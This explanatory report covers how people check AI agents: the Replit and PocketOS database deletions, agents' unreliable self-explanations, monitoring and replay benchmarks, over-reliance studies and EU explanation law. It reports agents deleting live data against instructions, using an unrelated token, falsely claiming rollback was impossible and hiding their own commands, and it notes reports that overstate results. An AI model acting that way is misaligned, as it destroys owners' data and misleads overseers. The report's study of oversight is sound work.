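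The confession was too harsh in one respect, because the rule the agent quoted against destructive commands covers git, a program that tracks versions of code, and the deletion was not a git command. The agent also didn't mention taking a token from an unrelated file, which made the deletion possible. Someone who read only the confession would conclude that the agent should guess less. Railway's remedy was to extend its 48-hour delay on deletions to those requested by programs, which protects customers regardless of an agent's reasoning.

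Crane treated the confession as proof, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing", and used it to argue that written rules cannot be an agent's only safeguard. That conclusion holds even if every reason the agent gave was false. The agent could quote the rules, so they were evidently in its instructions, and they did not prevent the deletion.

He depended on Railway rather than the agent to recover the data. After more than 30 hours, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. He restored a three-month-old backup and helped customers reconstruct bookings from payments, calendars and emails. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* that he confirmed on the Monday that the lost data was back.

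### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent nine days building an app with the agent of Replit, an online coding platform. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, but it ran a command that emptied a database of about 1,200 executives and as many companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post that LatestLY reproduces. SaaStr says the team had not realised that the live app and the test version shared one database.

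The agent first reported that the database appeared empty and said, "This suggests something happened between then and now that cleared the data" (Hackaday, 2025). It did not mention its own command. It later admitted, correctly, that it had broken an explicit instruction to make no more changes without permission.

When asked why it had deleted the database, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. Nobody can check that explanation. A log could show that the agent received empty results from the database before it ran the command, but not that anything like panic led it to do so. SaaStr's own analysis still uses the word, in quotation marks, to explain the deletion. Goedecke points out in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin asked the agent for an apology letter to Replit's support team, so some of its remorse came at his request.

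The agent's most consequential statement was its false claim to Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature could not restore the database and that the agent had destroyed every version. On 18 July, Lemkin posted that "the rollback did work", and Fortune (2025) also reports that he recovered the data. The feature had covered databases for two months. Soto (2025), writing for Replit's database supplier in *Replit App History*, explains that each checkpoint saved the data along with the code. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback included "any database changes".

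SaaStr accuses the agent of lying, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback. A simpler explanation is that the agent gave a plausible answer to a question it had no information about. Replit's earlier rollback feature was for code, so an answer based on older information would have sounded reasonable. By 1 August, Replit had given the agent access to its documentation (Replit, 2025).

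Lemkin told Fortune that he had relied on the agent's claim and would now challenge it. Vanlightly notes in *Remediation* that Lemkin got the data back only because he tried the rollback against the agent's advice. If he had given up, the false answer could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. Hackaday repeated the claim even after it had been corrected, telling readers on 23 July, five days after Lemkin's post, that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost.

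### What an agent can know about its own mistake

A language model writes an answer by repeatedly calculating which words are likely to come next, given the text it has received. When an owner questions an agent after an accident, that text includes the instructions, the agent's commands and their results, any reasoning it wrote before acting, and the owner's question. The text does not describe the calculations that made the agent choose the delete command over asking for help.

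The agent is therefore much like an outsider reading the transcript. It can look up the rule and the command that broke it, which is why both agents were mostly right about their violations. But it may have to infer why it broke the rule, and its training text contains many people who explain their mistakes by saying that they guessed or panicked. An accusing question makes such a confession even more likely. Once the agent has written "I panicked", it produces its next answer from text that includes that sentence.

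A model may still have some access to the causes of its actions. When it processes the same transcript again, it repeats much of the earlier calculation, and the models that Plunkett and colleagues trained could report something about their value weights. But those researchers could check the reports against many choices, while an owner can check an agent's account of an accident against only that one case.

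A partial check is to give the transcript to a different model and ask it why the agent acted as it did. If that explanation is equally convincing, the agent's own account probably adds little to the transcript. The agent's account may even be the worse one. *Strangers to Themselves* found that models' predictions about themselves were worse than other models' predictions about them.

### Finding the decisions that need a person's attention

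Users who read the record don't have to trust the agent's memory, but records can be very long. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether a language model could act as a monitor and pick out the decisions a user should check. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, published in October 2026, has three parts of 100 examples each.

| Part | How the researchers made it | What the monitor must find |
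|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | They deleted about five requirements from a program's specification | Behaviour in the code that the specification no longer covers |
| SilentSwap | They changed five behaviours in a program without causing its existing tests to fail | The changed behaviours |
| FeedbackTrace | They cut off a real session with a coding agent just before the user objected | The decision that the user was about to object to |

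FeedbackTrace comes closest to the two accidents. In one of its examples, an agent cleaning up after a session deletes saved data that the user wanted to keep. Its sessions average about 54,000 tokens (words or parts of words), roughly the length of a short book.

Given the original record, the eight models pointed to at least one of the right passages in 34 to 55 of the 100 sessions. Sun and colleagues then reorganised the record with conventional software, without a language model. The software groups each request with the actions and responses that followed, sorts these groups by task, and labels every item with its place in the original. Every model did better with the reorganised record, pointing to at least one right passage in 37 to 61 sessions.

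Longer sessions were harder to monitor. For three of the models, the average success rate with the original record fell from 67 per cent in the shortest third of sessions to 42 per cent in the longest third. Reorganising the record recovered about 11 percentage points of that loss, which is useful, but even the best monitors found none of the right passages in 39 sessions. Every session contained a decision worth flagging, so these scores do not show how often a monitor would flag harmless decisions to users.

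Users can also only object to decisions they notice, so FeedbackTrace probably leaves out the best-hidden ones. SilentSwap helps with this because the researchers planted the changes and know where they are. In one example, a program that should count only exact answers as correct starts accepting answers with a similar meaning, which changes what its score measures. Two other language models judged how well monitors located such changes, and the best monitor scored 0.61 out of 1.

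### Reports that overstate the result

An agent's report of a success can also mislead its owner. Sun and colleagues added their record-based review to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks adapted from real problems. Without the review, Codex did not disclose the main problem in any of them. Three of the problems would have made a result look better than it was:

- A model's score rose because some of the data reserved for checking it had entered its training.
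- A new method beat the old one, but the two had different search budgets.
- A test of a connection passed by reusing a saved response, without contacting the live service.

Every statement in a report of each result could have been true, since the score did rise, the new method did win and the test did pass. The review found the problems by tracing where the extra data came from, comparing the search records and looking for a live request, and then disclosed them to the user. These five cases illustrate what a review can catch, but not how often agents overstate results or how often a review would miss the overstatement.

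### Changing one step and running the task again

Even a complete record may not show which step caused a failure. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, identify that step by experiment, using a simulated back office for an online shop where agents issue refunds, handle product recalls and record damaged stock.

1. An agent fails a task, and software records everything it did.
2. Another model, the diagnoser, reads the record and proposes one different action at one step.
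3. The software restores the simulated office to its exact state before that step and carries out the new action. The original agent then continues without further help. The software does this five times.
4. As a control, the software does the same five times with the agent's original action.

The diagnoser's score is the success rate with its change minus the rate without it. This comparison is essential because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt without the change. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs from random steps and changed nothing, 27.7 per cent of the attempts succeeded.

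In one failed run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It took 44 steps and issued several refunds, but its email to the customer was incomplete. The diagnosers proposed different corrections, including these three.

| Proposed change | Successes with it | Successes without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a different email at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Look up a particular order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
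| Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Seven of the 13 diagnosers got the result in the first row. The proposal to increase the refund might have convinced a manager who read only the diagnosis, but it made the agent fail every attempt, when it would otherwise have succeeded in three of five.

Across 62 failures, the best diagnoser, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 points. The smallest gain was 32 points, for Claude Haiku 5.5, and it rose to 47 when the model could reason for longer. The differences between models were too small to rank them. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

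Failures were easier to repair when the agent had overlooked a source. In 33 of the failed tasks, some of the information was in images, and the agent opened no images in 17 of these. The diagnosers' changes raised the success rate by 50 points in those 17 tasks, compared with 28 points when the agent had looked at the images. A log of opened files would show such an omission without a replay.

Canale and Soulis also tested whether models could prevent the same failures. Five models watched recorded runs and saw each irreversible action, such as a refund, before it took effect. They could replace one action per run and did not know whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45 points when it diagnosed failures afterwards, but by only 31 when it intervened during the run. It often told the agent to read something early in the task, after which the agent could still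 make the same mistake. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two tests. A model's good explanation of a failure is therefore weak evidence that it would have prevented that failure.

Replay can show that a change would have helped without identifying the original cause, because a late correction can rescue a run that went wrong much earlier. The method also requires a system that software can restore exactly and a failure that recurs. Canale and Soulis kept only failures where the agent, when restarted with its original action, succeeded in at most one of five attempts.

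To test the agent's claim that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, engineers could rerun the task on a copy of PocketOS's system with the same files, token and storage volumes, since repeating the accident on live data would be unsafe. If the agent deleted the live volume in 20 of 100 runs when the staging and live volumes shared a name, and in none of 100 when the names differed, confusion between them would be a likely cause. If it deleted the live volume in only one run out of 1,000, the accident would be much harder to study, because engineers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it even once.

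The purchasing agent would be easier to investigate. Suppose supplier B's delivery took the cold-storage bay and the vaccines spoiled. If asked why it chose B, the agent might write that it gave the vaccine order too little weight. If the log shows that it never opened the warehouse calendar, and nothing else it read mentioned the order, that explanation is false. The company could then restore the state from before the purchase, have the agent read the calendar, and see how often it still chooses B.

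## How well people check an agent with the help of its explanations

If the purchasing agent had needed a manager's approval, the manager could have saved the vaccines by noticing the conflict in time. But people often miss such problems, even when they have an explanation. Researchers call it over-reliance when someone accepts a system's wrong recommendation, and they have run experiments to find out which explanations reduce it.

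### Explanations that increase agreement

In early studies, people who saw an AI's explanations made better decisions than people working alone, but the AI was usually far more accurate than the people. In one study, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent, and people with the AI's help 75 per cent. This improvement doesn't show that the explanations helped people check the AI, because anything that persuaded them to follow it would have raised their score. They would have scored higher still by always following it.

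Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, designed a fairer test. They recruited 1,626 people online and chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as a person. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the phrases that supported the AI's answer. For logic questions, it was a short argument prepared by one of the researchers, in the same tone whether the AI's answer was right or wrong.

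People working alone judged beer reviews correctly 82 per cent of the time. When they also saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the AI alone. With an explanation added, their accuracy was 88 per cent. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in the other two tasks either.

For beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw the case for the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, because the explanations made them more likely to agree with it in both situations. The averages hid this difference. For book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily see those mistakes themselves.

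When an AI is usually right, a small gain in people's accuracy on its right answers can cancel a large loss on its wrong ones. If the AI is right in 84 of 100 cases, an explanation that raises people's accuracy by 2 percentage points in those cases and lowers it by 10.5 points in the other 16 leaves the average unchanged. A company that loses much more from a bad purchase than from delaying a good one would be worse off with that explanation.

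### The cost of checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), by Daniel Weld and Raymond Fok, both members of Bansal's team, later proposed a reason for such results. It argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person check the AI's answer, and that most explanations instead describe how the AI reached it.

Their clearest example is a maze. If an AI says only that a route exists from the entrance to the exit, a person has to solve the maze to check. If it also draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. (A route that does cross a wall proves only that this one fails, since another might exist.)

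The same drawing would be much less useful if the maze had three exits and people had to check which was closest. A line to the recommended exit shows that it can be reached, but not that the other exits are further away. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest routes to all three. Likewise, a manager checking a choice between two suppliers needs both delivery dates.

Checking takes time, and most checks find nothing. If one in 50 of an agent's proposals is wrong and a proper check takes ten minutes, even a manager who never missed an error would spend more than eight hours for each one found. If explanations cut each check to one minute, the manager would spend 50 minutes per error found and have much less reason to skip checks.

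Fok and Weld compiled 29 comparisons from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation helped people check the answer in five of them, and in all five, people and AI together outperformed either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the combination did not outperform both. In the remaining three, the AI's answer and confidence were enough without an explanation. This fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, so the comparisons are weaker evidence than a new experiment would be.

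One of the five was a maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023). According to the summary in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), over-reliance fell when explanations made checking manageable, but people tended to accept the AI's answer when checking seemed to take more effort than it was worth. Later work has qualified the finding of Bansal and colleagues by showing that explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make errors easy enough to find.

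For a single decision, Fok and Weld think it matters more that an explanation lets people check the decision than that it faithfully describes how the agent made it. If a purchasing agent picked supplier B because it came first in the list, but attached both suppliers' quotes and delivery records, a manager could still work out whether B was the better choice. But the manager would not learn that the agent favours whichever supplier comes first, which would matter for every later purchase.

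They also object to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time would be sensible to accept advice that is right 99.999 per cent of the time, even in a case where it proves wrong. On this view, a manager over-relies on an agent only by deferring to it where the manager's own judgement would probably be better.

### A spreadsheet agent that pauses at each step

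The study by Sabouri and colleagues, published in April 2026, applies these ideas to an agent that does a whole spreadsheet task. Spreadsheets are hard to review because each cell shows a number and hides the formula behind it. If the agent looks up prices in the wrong column, the result may still look like an ordinary price.

The researchers first built a simple prototype for Microsoft Excel. The agent divided its work into steps and paused after each one until the user clicked to continue. At each step, it described in plain language what it had done and highlighted every cell it had changed. The user could also type a correction, and the agent would redo that step and adjust the later ones.

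Eight people aged 26 to 30 spent 15 minutes using an agent to work out what a food warehouse should reorder and at what cost. They liked the step-by-step descriptions but could not properly judge the agent's choices. A description such as "Insert IFERROR month-over-month profit growth formula" covers what the agent did, but not why it chose this or what else it could have done. One participant complained about this omission, and three wanted to ask follow-up questions.

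Similarly, the highlighting showed which cells had changed but not how the agent had calculated them or which other cells they depended on. Users could click on cells one at a time to see the formulas, but this was impractical for a long column. Five of the eight users also hesitated to correct a step because they could not tell how the correction would affect later steps.

The redesigned tool, PISTA, addressed each complaint.

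| Difficulty with the prototype | Change in PISTA |
|---|---|
| No way to ask why the agent chose an option | A button for questions, with some suggested |
| Highlighted cells did not show the calculation | Each step shows the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills |
| Corrections might upset later steps | A correction that affects later steps starts a new branch, and the original stays available for comparison |
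| Users left important requirements out of their instructions | Before starting, the agent lists its assumptions, such as how to treat missing values, for the user to edit |
| Users did not know what to question or what else to try | Suggested alternatives at each step |

PISTA also stops less often. It groups minor operations together and pauses when the agent changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. For example, if one formula fills 500 cells, the user checks only that formula.

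Sixteen people aged 21 to 31 then tested PISTA. Twelve were graduate students and the others worked in financial analytics. Each person did one task with PISTA and another with an ordinary version of the same agent, which changed the spreadsheet directly and wrote a summary afterwards. Each task had five requirements. One task was to calculate prices with a lookup formula, summarise the costs and colour-code them. The other was to weight expected revenue by probability and remove duplicates.

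| Average per session | PISTA | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Problems found | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

The last two differences were statistically significant. People using PISTA gave fuller accounts of what the agent had done, including which formulas it had used and why they worked. They could also correct the agent with short instructions about one step instead of rewriting the whole request. They sent fewer prompts as well. The average was 4.00 with the ordinary agent, while the paper gives two different averages for PISTA, 3.18 and 2.19.

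The evidence that people caught more errors with PISTA is much weaker. The averages imply totals of about 34 problems with PISTA and 28 without it, over 16 sessions each, and the count includes problems that the tool itself pointed out. Sabouri and colleagues don't report a significance test for the difference or say how many problems there were to find, so the share that people missed is unknown. The finished spreadsheets were about equally good with either tool and met only about half the requirements.

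Participants nevertheless trusted PISTA more. Sabouri and colleagues see this trust as well founded because people had watched the work develop. But trust is well founded only if people trust correct results more than incorrect ones, which the study did not measure. One participant said they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking because they trusted PISTA more, which could be the start of over-reliance. The study shows that step-by-step explanations improve understanding, but not whether they improve the result.

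### Drawing the reasoning as a graph

*GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that directly measured whether people noticed wrong reasoning. The 204 American participants each answered 15 questions. After each answer, they read a language model's reasoning about the question and could change their answer. The reasoning led to a wrong answer on five of the 15 questions.

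About half the participants saw the reasoning as ordinary text with headings and bullet points. The others saw the same content as a graph. Each box contained a fact or an intermediate conclusion in a few words, and coloured lines showed which boxes supported or contradicted others. They could open a box to read the full sentence.

Some participants were given verbal puzzles, such as working out when somebody could have visited a park from a list of their movements that day. On hard puzzles, people with the graph accepted wrong reasoning 20 percentage points less often than people with text, and replaced the model's wrong answer with the right one 18 points more often. The graph had no clear effect on easy puzzles, but the experiment could hardly have detected a difference there because only one easy question came with wrong reasoning.

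Other participants had visual puzzles, in which they chose the picture that completed a pattern. Here the graph made people worse at checking answers, and those who had it corrected wrong answers less often, by 23 points, and rejected right ones more often, by 19 points.

The difference is probably due to how much effort checking takes. In a verbal puzzle, each line in the graph is one inference, and the reader can ask whether it follows. In a visual puzzle, the boxes describe shapes in words, so the reader has to match every description to the picture. Participants asked for highlights on the picture itself. The kind of error may matter too. In verbal puzzles, the model mostly drew bad conclusions from correct facts, which a graph exposes. In visual puzzles, it often misdescribed the picture, and a graph doesn't help readers notice that.

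People preferred the less effective format for both kinds of puzzle. They found the graph more tiring and less satisfying for verbal puzzles, but more engaging and helpful for visual ones. The studies of reward bars and goal conflicts also found that what people liked differed from what helped them.

The graph also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. With it, they accepted fewer wrong answers but became more likely to reject right ones.

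### Shorter answers to "why this and not that?"

Contrastive explanations could make an agent easier to check by leaving out whatever does not distinguish the chosen action from the alternative. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) computes them for agents that act on explicit goals, beliefs and preferences.

One such agent wants coffee and fetches its own staff card so that it can use the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts: it wants kitchen coffee, it has a card, a staff card is available, Ann is not in her office (where there is better coffee), it prefers its own card to a colleague's, and it prefers the kitchen to the shop. If the user asks why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, the contrastive explanation has only two parts: it has a card and it prefers its own. In 1,000 randomly generated agents, the typical contrastive explanation stayed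 about the same length however long the full one was.

Winikoff then surveyed people about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations for each. Of 161 responses, 104 passed the quality checks. One group read full explanations, another read contrastive ones and a third read none.

Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones (median 3.5 against 3.0 out of 5 for the robot, and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone). People felt they understood the system better in only one of the six situations, and were more confident that it had acted correctly in two. Neither kind of explanation produced more trust than no explanation. In two situations, people who read full explanations were less confident in the system's action than people who read no explanation.

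These results are little evidence of how well people check an agent, because the survey recorded how people felt about systems that were working properly and gave them no errors to find. Greater trust would be a good result for a reliable robot but a bad one for an agent that had overlooked a vaccine order. Winikoff cites a driving experiment by Omeiza and colleagues that used a more useful measure. Contrastive explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding of a self-driving car, but people who received them were better at judging who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

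A contrastive explanation can also compare the action with the wrong alternative. In one situation, the explanation compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air. It left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip, and participants preferred the full explanation. Winikoff suggests letting users name the alternative themselves.

### How developers check coding agents

People in experiments have one task and a reason to concentrate on it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about what they do at work. Twelve used agents daily, and 12 worked for the same large technology company as the researchers.

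They put in much of their effort before the agent started, listing actions it must never take, agreeing on a plan with it and dividing large tasks into small ones. They rarely watched it work and did most of their checking afterwards, when they reviewed the finished code.

Reviewing was expensive. One developer spent a long time on a change as small as a font size because the agent had written the code and they did not know their way around it. Asking the agent to fix a mistake meant reviewing everything again, since it might have changed something else. The developers had therefore adopted four shortcuts:

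- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it.
- They treated code that passed its tests as correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasons or its summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One had released a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier.

Each shortcut replaces a laborious check with an easier one, and each can fail. The agent may not follow its plan, and the plan itself may be bad. Sabouri and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues (2025) in which flawed but plausible plans easily misled people. Tests are a stronger check because they run the code, but they cover only what somebody thought to test. Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is the riskiest shortcut, because the developer is least able to notice an error there.

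Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Some developers matched their effort to the risk: one read every line of code for serious projects, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. We cannot tell from the interviews how many errors got through. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, and larger ones would leave more to review at the end.

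### Whether agents push people out of the loop

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the problem gets worse in three stages. First, agents produce more than people can read and ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention. People who rely on agents then lose practice at the work, and with it the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. Finally, if companies train agents on people's approvals, tired reviewers will reward confident, easily skimmed proposals, and the agents will produce more of them.

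The second stage comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on automation. Operators of a reliable machine get little practice, yet they must take over in the rare emergencies that need the most skill.

The three stages are not equally well supported. Approval fatigue is plausible and fits what developers say about their work. The evidence for lost skills includes studies from several fields, but some of it is indirect. One study found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, which does not establish that they would later miss an agent's errors. The paper also relies on the 17 developer interviews, which Passi helped to analyse, but these recorded each person's habits at one time and so cannot show a decline. Mitchell and colleagues themselves call the training loop "potential". Their warning that "oversight degrades the overseer" is reasonable, but nobody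 has yet demonstrated the whole process in people supervising agents.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages to read, whereas an agent takes actions that someone must authorise while it works. They also argue that better-aligned AI won't make oversight unnecessary, since companies need oversight now and agents will still face users with conflicting needs.

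The third objection, that better explanations and records will solve the problem, is the most relevant here. The paper partly agrees, and some of its proposals are interface changes, such as grouping related actions into one review. But it replies that explanations can themselves be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and that a better interface alone cannot fully solve the fatigue of approving requests over long sessions. The graph experiment supports both sides. A better format helped people find errors in hard verbal puzzles, but participants found it more tiring, and the study took them only 47 minutes on average.

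Their remedies therefore include changes to the job as well as the software. Reviewers could write down their own choice before seeing the agent's, take breaks, and regularly do the work without AI. Someone who benefits from a proposal should not approve it. Companies could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers notice them. If a reviewer caught 12 of 20, the estimated detection rate would be 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. The planted errors would also have to resemble real ones. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

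In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) had made a related case in July, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. One response to the August paper is a short essay by the consultant Mark Neely (2026), *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*. Neely largely agrees but defends approval requests early in a project, when reading every output teaches people what the agent does. Later in the project, he recommends fewer requests, a short list of actions that always need approval, and a second check by a different system. A second system could catch errors that a tired person misses, as long as it does not share the agent's blind spots.

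Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, is more pessimistic about large groups of agents. He estimates that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten, and he would outlaw large swarms. This number is a rough judgement, and a sensible limit would surely depend on what the agents do. Ten agents that each propose one purchase a day would be easier to supervise than one that edits thousands of files.

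### Features that helped people find errors

The best evidence supports explanations divided into separate steps that a reader can check one at a time. In the graph experiment, the graph and the text contained the same information, so the improvement on hard verbal puzzles came from the layout. The visual puzzles showed that the steps helped only when people could easily compare them with the problem itself.

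Someone checking an AI's explanations also needs the right material to compare them with. Fok and Weld compare two explanations that highlight text. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can quickly confirm the answer. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader can confirm that the praise is there and still be misled, because the review ends by calling the film terrible. To check that answer, the reader has to read the parts that the AI did not highlight.

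Showing people the case for another answer can help them question an AI's recommendation. When the AI was unsure, Bansal and colleagues highlighted the evidence for both answers, and people agreed with the AI less often than those who saw only the evidence for its own answer. Their final accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because doubting the AI's answer did not always lead them to the right one. Justified doubt may still be enough for a manager who can postpone a purchase and ask for more information.

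Listing assumptions before the work starts looks promising, but the only evidence is what users said. Five of the 16 people who tried PISTA said its editable list of assumptions drew their attention to discrepancies they would otherwise have missed. People made less use of the formulas and cell dependencies that the first users had requested, and only six were recorded using them.

For supplier B, the most useful line in the explanation might be "assumes that the cold-storage bay is free that week", with a link to the warehouse calendar, because a manager could check it in seconds.

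## The Austrian credit-score case and legal duties to explain

When an automated system turns someone down, they see only what the company chooses to disclose, unless the law entitles them to more. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on how much a company must disclose, in a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract.

### What CK asked for and what she received

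In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a contract to a woman identified as CK because the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved".

That phrase comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The right applies when a decision about a person is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects.

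The firm had told CK her score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. It argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling her anything else. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that this explanation was insufficient, and the decision became final. The firm provided nothing further, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the decision ruled that the firm had done enough, so CK went to court again.

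"Equal weighting" describes value weights, and the description may have been true. But it explained very little, because it would apply to every customer the firm scored by the same method, including those it rated highly. CK also needed to know which factors the firm had weighted and how she had scored on each.

An expert appointed by the second court thought that the firm should provide at least:

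- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given her on each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value (for example, if all ages from 30 to 39 counted alike)

To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. If the formula did not reproduce those scores, she would know that the firm had used a different one.

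The score and other information that CK received suggested very good credit, but according to the assessment behind the refusal, she could not afford €10 a month. The firm seemed to have explained a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal, which was good reason to check its explanation.

The scoring firm had to explain the refusal even though it came from the phone company. This follows from a CJEU ruling of December 2023 about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, a low SCHUFA score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so the court treated the score itself as the decision. The same reasoning might apply to other companies whose staff approve nearly everything software recommends about people.

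### The procedure the firm actually applied

The CJEU compared language versions of the GDPR to decide what "meaningful information about the logic involved" means. For "meaningful", the Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian version uses a word for "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish versions stress importance. For "logic", the Czech version uses a word for "procedure" and the Polish version a word for "principles". The court treated these meanings as complementary and held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result.

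A complex formula alone or a detailed description of every step would not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The explanation is meant to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they cannot do without understanding the reasons. The court also held that a company must explain its system even if it is complicated. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

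If the Vienna court confirmed that the real assessment differed from the result the firm had sent to CK, the firm would have to explain the difference.

The phrase "actually applied" in effect requires the explanation to be faithful. A lender that used a language model could not meet this requirement with a fluent account that the model made up after the decision. The lender also could not excuse a vague answer by saying that nobody fully understands how the model works.

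The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to determine whether the explanation is accurate. The CJEU answered this together with other questions. It required a description of the real procedure, but did not adopt the expert's list or give CK a general right to check the explanation herself. Because the CJEU interprets EU law and does not settle the dispute, the Vienna court still had to decide exactly what the firm must disclose.

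### Answers about different data

The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation that told CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. OptiGuide gives supply-chain planners the same kind of what-if answer.

Suppose a firm scores applicants from 0 to 100 on three equally weighted factors and requires an average of 50 (the numbers are invented).

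| Factor | Applicant's score | Score needed if only this factor changed |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 60 | 75 |
| Time at current address | 45 | 60 |
| Neighbourhood | 30 | 45 |
| Average | 45 | 50 |

The firm could truthfully tell the applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for longer. She would not learn from this that her neighbourhood had lowered her score the most, though she might have wanted to challenge that factor as unfair. Even what-if answers for all three factors might not show her this, since each describes a change worth the same 15 points, so she would also need the middle column.

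Even when a system is too complex to describe, the firm can give a what-if answer by changing one item of data, running the system again and reporting the result. A regulator can repeat the test.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to information about themselves if it would reveal a company's trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the comparison scores that CK's expert wanted.

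A court that holds the formula and CK's data could test faithfulness without publishing the formula, by having an expert recalculate her score and compare it with the one behind the refusal. The judgment requires the court to balance the interests, but it does not require this recalculation.

The process can also be very slow. When the CJEU ruled, more than five years after CK won her case in Austria, it was still unclear what the firm had to tell her. The European Commission has also proposed amending the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the amendments as still under negotiation in the summer of 2026.

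### The EU AI Act

The AI Act adds separate duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including credit assessment and employment, while Annex I concerns products such as medical devices. Three of the Act's articles deal directly with explanations.

*Article 13* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers to make a system transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The requirement applies to the design of the whole system, and a developer could meet it without explaining each decision separately.

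Under Article 14 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the developer must enable the people who oversee a system to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal effects of this attempt to "de-bias" human oversight. Awareness is a modest aim, since a reviewer can know about over-reliance and still lack the time or information to check a proposal. A developer could also warn reviewers in writing about over-reliance and still give them explanations that make them more likely to accept wrong answers, as happened in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

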